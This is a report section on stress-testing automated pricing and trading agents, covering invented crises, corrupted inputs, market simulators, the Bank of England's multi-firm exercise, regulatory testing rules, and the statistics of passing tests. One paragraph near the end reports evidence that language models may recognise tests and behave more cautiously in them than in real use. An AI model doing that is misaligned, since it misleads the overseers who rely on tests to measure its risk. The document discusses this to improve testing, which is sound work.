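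Testing pricing agents raises a similar problem. If a shop sold its last 100 cans of fuel at £10, the sales record doesn't show how many people would have paid £30, so the tester has to assume a number. Language models raise another problem, because their training data may include accounts of March 2020 and what prices did next. Changing the names and dates in the test helps, but a famous crash may still be recognisable.

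### Inventing a crisis

The next crisis will differ from the recorded ones, so testers also invent scenarios. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) explains that a useful scenario must be both severe and plausible. Setting every price to its worst recorded level may produce a combination that is very unlikely to occur.

The paper's method starts from observed data and makes them more extreme, while keeping the combinations that cause large losses. In a simple version, a tester who finds that a fund loses most on days when shares fall by 4 per cent and corporate bonds by 1 per cent might try falls of 12 and 3 per cent. This keeps the scenario coherent, but it also relies on assets moving together as they did in the past. A tester who relied on earlier panics, when Treasuries rose, would have missed the selling of Treasuries in March 2020.

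A reverse stress test starts with a bad outcome and looks for the most likely way to reach it. It can find a gap in the ride-hailing mode described earlier, whose alert starts when requests exceed four times their normal level. The bad outcome here is a doubled fare with no alert, which could happen if requests tripled while half of the drivers went home. Fares would surge because cars were scarce, but nobody would get a call because the alert counts only requests.

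### False and missing data

Other tests corrupt the agent's inputs without simulating a crisis. The tester can freeze a price, delay a feed, send the same order confirmation twice or invent a headline. These tests take few resources to run, and the right response is clear because the tester knows which input was corrupted.

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) disturbed four parts of language-model trading agents: market information, strategy, the record of holdings and the execution of trades. A small fault in one part could spread until an agent had put nearly everything into a few holdings or kept increasing its exposure. For example, if an agent is meant to hold 1,000 shares but its record misses every purchase, it would buy another 1,000 each minute and own 60,000 after an hour. A position limit that uses the same record would not stop it, so the limit has to use a separate count,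 such as the exchange's own confirmations.

Detecting corrupted news also requires a second source. Of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed, none both checked where a report came from and confirmed it with another source. None described a way to halt the agent without first querying the language model, which is a serious gap if the model is faulty.

A test of this kind shows whether one agent handles a bad input safely, but not what would happen if a thousand agents received the same input, which would depend on how their orders moved the market.

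### Simulated markets that react

In an agent-based simulation, programs play the other traders and respond to the agent under test. *ABIDES* (2019), a widely used simulator, had 100 background traders that tended to pull a share's price back towards its historical path. Adding a trader that bought a fixed fraction of the shares on offer raised the price despite this pull, and a larger fraction raised it more. A replay of recorded market data could not have shown this effect.

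The simulated traders may not behave like real ones, though. In the earliest models, orders arrived at constant rates whatever the state of the order book, so the models could not reproduce panic selling. Newer simulators learn from records of real orders. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (2026) objects that researchers judge these by how closely their output resembles past markets, when a tester needs to know how they respond to a new order. A simulator can match the usual spreads and volumes but still let the price recover too quickly after a large sale, and an agent trained in it would learn to sell too fast.

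A simulated market's response to added orders is hard to check because historical data only cover what happened without them. *TradeFM* (2026) describes a simulator that received abnormal orders at ten times the normal frequency and produced a price path that its developers call realistic, but there is no record of the real market under those orders to compare it with.

One partial solution is to test whether a simulator can reproduce known crashes. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) requires the simulated price to fall by 8 to 12 per cent and recover within 15 to 35 minutes for the 2010 flash crash, and to fall by 25 to 45 per cent for March 2020. The paper puts the 2010 fall at about 9.7 per cent in roughly four minutes, but the E-mini fell by nearly 5 per cent in its steepest three and a half minutes, so a simulator that reproduced those minutes accurately would fail the test. Passing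 would not prove much either, since a simulation can produce a fall of the right size for the wrong reason.

Simulation is therefore better for comparing two versions of an agent than for predicting how far a market will fall. If version A deepens the crash in every simulated market and version B deepens it in none, B is probably safer, even if all the markets are somewhat unrealistic.

### Fifty firms and one scenario

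A simulation contains only the behaviour its designers thought of. An alternative is to ask real firms what they would do, tell them what the others answered, and ask again. The Bank of England (2024) did this in its system-wide exploratory scenario, which it describes as the world's first exercise of its kind. Around 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses took part.

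The Bank gave them a hypothetical crisis lasting ten business days. Geopolitical tensions suddenly broke out, a hedge fund defaulted, and yields on gilts (UK government bonds) rose by 1.15 percentage points. The extra yield that investors demand on sterling corporate bonds rose by 1.3 percentage points. In the first round, which began in November 2023, the funds and insurers modelled their losses day by day and explained how they would respond. Banks reported how much they would lend and trade.

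The Bank then added up the answers and found that the plans could not all work. Many funds expected to raise cash through repo, which means borrowing against bonds, but banks were unlikely to lend all that the funds wanted. For example, if three funds each plan to borrow £5 billion from a bank that intends to lend £6 billion in total, they will be £9 billion short, even though each plan looks sound on its own. If the funds sell bonds to raise the missing cash, bond prices fall for everyone.

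For the second round, the Bank discussed these mismatches with the firms and made the scenario more severe to reflect their first answers. Corporate bonds lost more value, and repo and hedging derivatives became harder to get. Firms then revised their plans, including what they expected to buy and sell at the new prices.

The funds, insurers and pension schemes faced about £94 billion of collateral demands. They met most of their immediate needs by handing over bonds and other assets they already held. Gilt purchases and sales roughly balanced, but further sales would soon have exhausted the banks' willingness to buy. The corporate bond market fared worse, suffering what the Bank calls a "jump to illiquidity" as pension schemes and others sold bonds faster than banks and other buyers would take them.

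The Bank stresses that these results are not a forecast. They depend on what firms owned on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were net lenders in the gilt repo market. During 2024, hedge funds became large net borrowers. The exercise also had only two rounds, and the revised plans could have led other firms to change theirs again.

The exercise has a larger limitation as a test of automated agents, because it moved in daily steps and gave people time to think about their answers. The Bank consulted non-bank trading firms, but they were not participants. A version for automated agents might connect firms' actual programs to one simulated market, though firms would be reluctant to expose valuable code to rivals.

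A second exercise, on private markets, also has two rounds. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE launches system wide exploratory scenario exercise focussing on private markets* (2025) reported that most of it would take place in 2026. Parliament's Treasury Committee called for stress tests specifically of AI-driven market shocks. Breeden (2026) agreed in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that stress tests are valuable for AI. She described AI scenarios within the Bank's wider testing and separate simulations of herding, but did not commit the Bank to a dedicated AI stress test of firms.

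The case for testing across firms also came up in the AI Consortium, a group of industry and academic experts that the Bank and the FCA convene. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, members distinguished two ways trouble could spread: an outage at a shared supplier could spread it within minutes, or similar errors could build up slowly at many firms and become visible only when somebody compared them. A firm that tested only its own systems would not find these slower errors.

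### Project Logos

The simulations Breeden mentioned include Project Logos. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, launched it in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project will build a simulated financial market in which language-model agents manage investment portfolios. Other portfolio managers will follow fixed rules, so researchers can compare the two under the same conditions. The researchers want to know how the language-model agents interpret information, divide their money and respond to limits over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

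According to a BIS poster, the project will examine whether agents amplify stress and whether interventions can change their behaviour. BIS plans to produce a proof of concept and a report. When BIS last updated the project's page on 4 June 2026, it listed the project as ongoing and had published no results.

Logos focuses on portfolios, so it is more relevant to a sell-off that lasts for days than to a flash crash. Its fixed-rule managers provide a useful comparison, because a finding that language-model agents all sell in a panic would mean little if the fixed-rule managers sold too.

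### What regulators require of trading algorithms

The EU's main testing rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, known as RTS 6, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. The regulation's chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems* covers testing, deployment, yearly reviews and later changes.

| When | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Before deployment | Test, away from live systems, that the algorithm does nothing unintended, does not add to disorder, keeps working in stressed markets and can be switched off if necessary |
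| Before connecting to an exchange | Check that the algorithm works correctly with the exchange's matching system and data |
| At deployment | Get approval from a person whom senior management has chosen, and set limits on orders, positions, instruments and exchanges |
| Before a material change | Have a designated person review the change; test again if it is substantial |
| Every year | Review all algorithms and controls in a validation report, and run stress tests |

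The annual stress tests must use twice the highest message count and trading volume that the firm handled in the previous six months. They check whether the systems can cope with the load, but reveal little about whether the algorithm makes sensible decisions, since a system can process twice the peak number of orders and still sell far too much. The required load also falls after a quiet six months. A firm whose busiest day in that period had one million messages has to test only two million, even if it handled five million in a crisis the year before.

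The regulation sets these volumes as a minimum and requires firms to design tests that suit their business. It does not specify which crises they must simulate, so practice varies. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten firms that trade with their own money. Some tested their algorithms on invented scenarios, some on past crises and some on both. The best firms quickly added each new crisis to their test data, while others used simple simulations or seemed to consider too few scenarios. Firms that had bought an algorithm relied on the supplier's simulations. Many firms also began live trading with small pilot orders, which limit the harm from a fault but reveal little about large orders.

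The FCA's review created no new requirements, and neither did the main European document of 2026, a non-binding briefing for national supervisors. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) on 26 February after a review of pre-trade controls. The flash crash of May 2022, when a Citigroup trader mistyped an order, had prompted that review. ESMA expects firms to apply size limits to the whole order as well as to the smaller orders that an algorithm makes from it.

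The briefing also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. If daily retraining makes an agent's typical order 1 per cent larger each time, its orders are 12 times as large after 250 trading days, although no single change looks important. A firm can catch this by comparing the agent with the last fully tested version instead of the previous day's. ESMA suggests considering a retest after retraining a learned component, replacing a data feed or changing the kill switch. It also wants supervisors to check how firms' annual reviews take account of AI.

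In July 2026, Britain's FCA proposed moving RTS 7, the standard for trading venues, into its own rulebook, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*. The FCA also proposed revoking RTS 8, the British version of the market-making rules described earlier.

RTS 6 applies to investment firms. A supermarket or ride-hailing company has no duty under it to test a pricing agent.

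### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose an agent goes through 300 independent simulated crises without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a result is

(1 − p)^300

An agent that fails in 1 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 independent runs without a failure. A clean record over 300 runs therefore rules out a failure rate above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not a lower one. As a rule of thumb, n clean runs rule out a failure rate above about 3/n at the same confidence, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes roughly 3,000 clean runs.

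A one per cent chance of failure in each emergency may be too high. A ride-hailing company in 20 cities, with one emergency a year in each, would have an 18 per cent chance each year of at least one failure.

In practice, many test runs are also not independent. If the 300 runs are small variations on 20 past crises, they may provide little more information than 20 runs, which are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. The runs must also resemble the crises the agent will face. Deliberately extreme scenarios are good for finding faults, but the share of them that an agent fails is not its failure rate in ordinary emergencies.

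Several firms that share one model do not solve this by pooling their results. Suppose ten firms use it and each runs the same 300 scenarios. If ρ is the correlation between two firms' failures in the same scenario, their 3,000 runs are worth roughly

3,000 / (1 + 9ρ)

independent ones.

| Correlation between firms' failures (ρ) | Equivalent independent runs | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
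| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1,580 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 545 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.0% |

The firms would learn more if they divided 3,000 different scenarios among themselves, but they would still be testing only one model. When the supplier updates it, all ten firms' results go out of date at once. In February, members of the AI Consortium noted that firms may have little control over such updates and little notice of them (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). They also said that shared dependencies can make firms fail together even if their models differ.

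Correlation matters even more in the crisis itself. If ten firms' agents each fail in 1 per cent of crises, all ten will practically never fail at once when their failures are independent, but will do so in one crisis out of 100 when they always fail together.

Breeden cited evidence in her June speech that some language models behave differently in tests than in real use. A model may recognise a test from details such as artificial company names or unusually tidy data, and may then act more cautiously. For example, an agent might fail in 5 per cent of real crises but in none of the tests it recognises. If it recognises four out of five tests, its measured failure rate will be 1 per cent, and running more tests of the same kind will not correct the error.

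Testers can make tests more like real use by using realistic data and by running the agent on live information without carrying out its decisions. They can also compare its behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour in real use. None of this guarantees that the agent cannot tell a test from real use, which is a reason to put the most important limits in separate software and test that software on its own.

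### A test plan for two agents

The first agent in this plan is the ride-hailing agent from the previous section, which normally receives 40 requests every five minutes and has a median multiplier of 1.2. The thresholds are illustrative, and a company would set its own before seeing any results.

| Test | What the tester does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Feeds in 40 past surges, including storms, rail strikes, concerts and attacks | Every emergency starts an alert within ten minutes of the first jump in requests; no more than one harmless surge in ten does |
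| Invented crisis | Triples requests while half the drivers log off | The multiplier stays at or below 1.8 unless a manager approves more |
| False data | Freezes the request count, then imitates a police account | The agent charges no more than the usual fare for that hour and calls the manager; the imitation does not start an emergency |
| Simulation | Adds riders and drivers who respond to fares and pay | The cap adds at most five minutes to the average wait, and no car picks up inside the police cordon |
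| Silent trial | Runs the agent on live data for eight weeks without charging its fares | A manager can explain every fare that differs from the current system's by more than 10 per cent |

The mode as described would fail the second test, because 120 requests are too few to start its alert. The company could add a trigger based on the multiplier and then repeat all the tests, since the new trigger may cause more false alarms.

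The second agent sells £20 million of one company's shares over a day for a pension fund. It may account for at most 5 per cent of trading and sell at most £100,000 of shares a minute.

| Test | What the tester does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Feeds in March 2020 and three flash crashes | The agent sends no order during a pause or on a price more than two seconds old |
| Invented crisis | Raises volume fivefold while bids fall to 1 per cent of normal | Sales never exceed £100,000 a minute, and stop when the next order would use more than a tenth of the nearby bids |
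| False data | Sends a price of −1, a fake headline and a record that misses completed sales | New orders stop within a second of the bad price or a mismatch with the exchange's count; the headline alone changes nothing; total sales never exceed £20 million |
| Simulation | Adds 100 copies of the agent to a market that is falling by 9 per cent | The copies deepen the fall by less than one percentage point |
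| Capacity | Sends twice the six-month peak of messages, then ten times | The agent works normally at twice the peak; at ten times it may stop, but it cancels its open orders |

Both agents then face 300 scenarios that their developers have not seen. If an agent breaches a limit even once, it is repaired and tested on 300 fresh scenarios, because reusing the old ones would mostly test the repair. Every attempt should be recorded, since repeated attempts raise the chance of passing by luck. An agent that fails 1 per cent of scenarios passes one batch about 5 per cent of the time, but if its developers try 20 batches without lowering that failure rate, it has a 63 per cent chance of passing at least one.

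Drills test whether people can take over from an agent. They should be unannounced, and some should be held at night or on a public holiday, since Citigroup's error happened on a public holiday. Someone must take control within ten minutes and, within another two minutes, be able to state what the pricing agent is charging, or how many shares the trading agent has sold and how many remain. The trading drill continues until that person has decided what to do with the unsold shares, because a kill switch leaves them in the fund.

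Half of the drills should simulate a false shock, such as a broken price feed, where staff should stop the agent. The other half should simulate a real shock, where stopping the agent would do harm, so staff who always press the kill switch would fail half the time. At least one drill a year should include 300 alerts of which only one matters, and the team passes if it finds that alert within two minutes. Before the agent restarts, a second person has to confirm that its data are correct.

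No company can hold 300 realistic drills a year, and twelve flawless monthly drills are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent. Both agents should therefore have to pass every test in the tables with nobody answering the phone.
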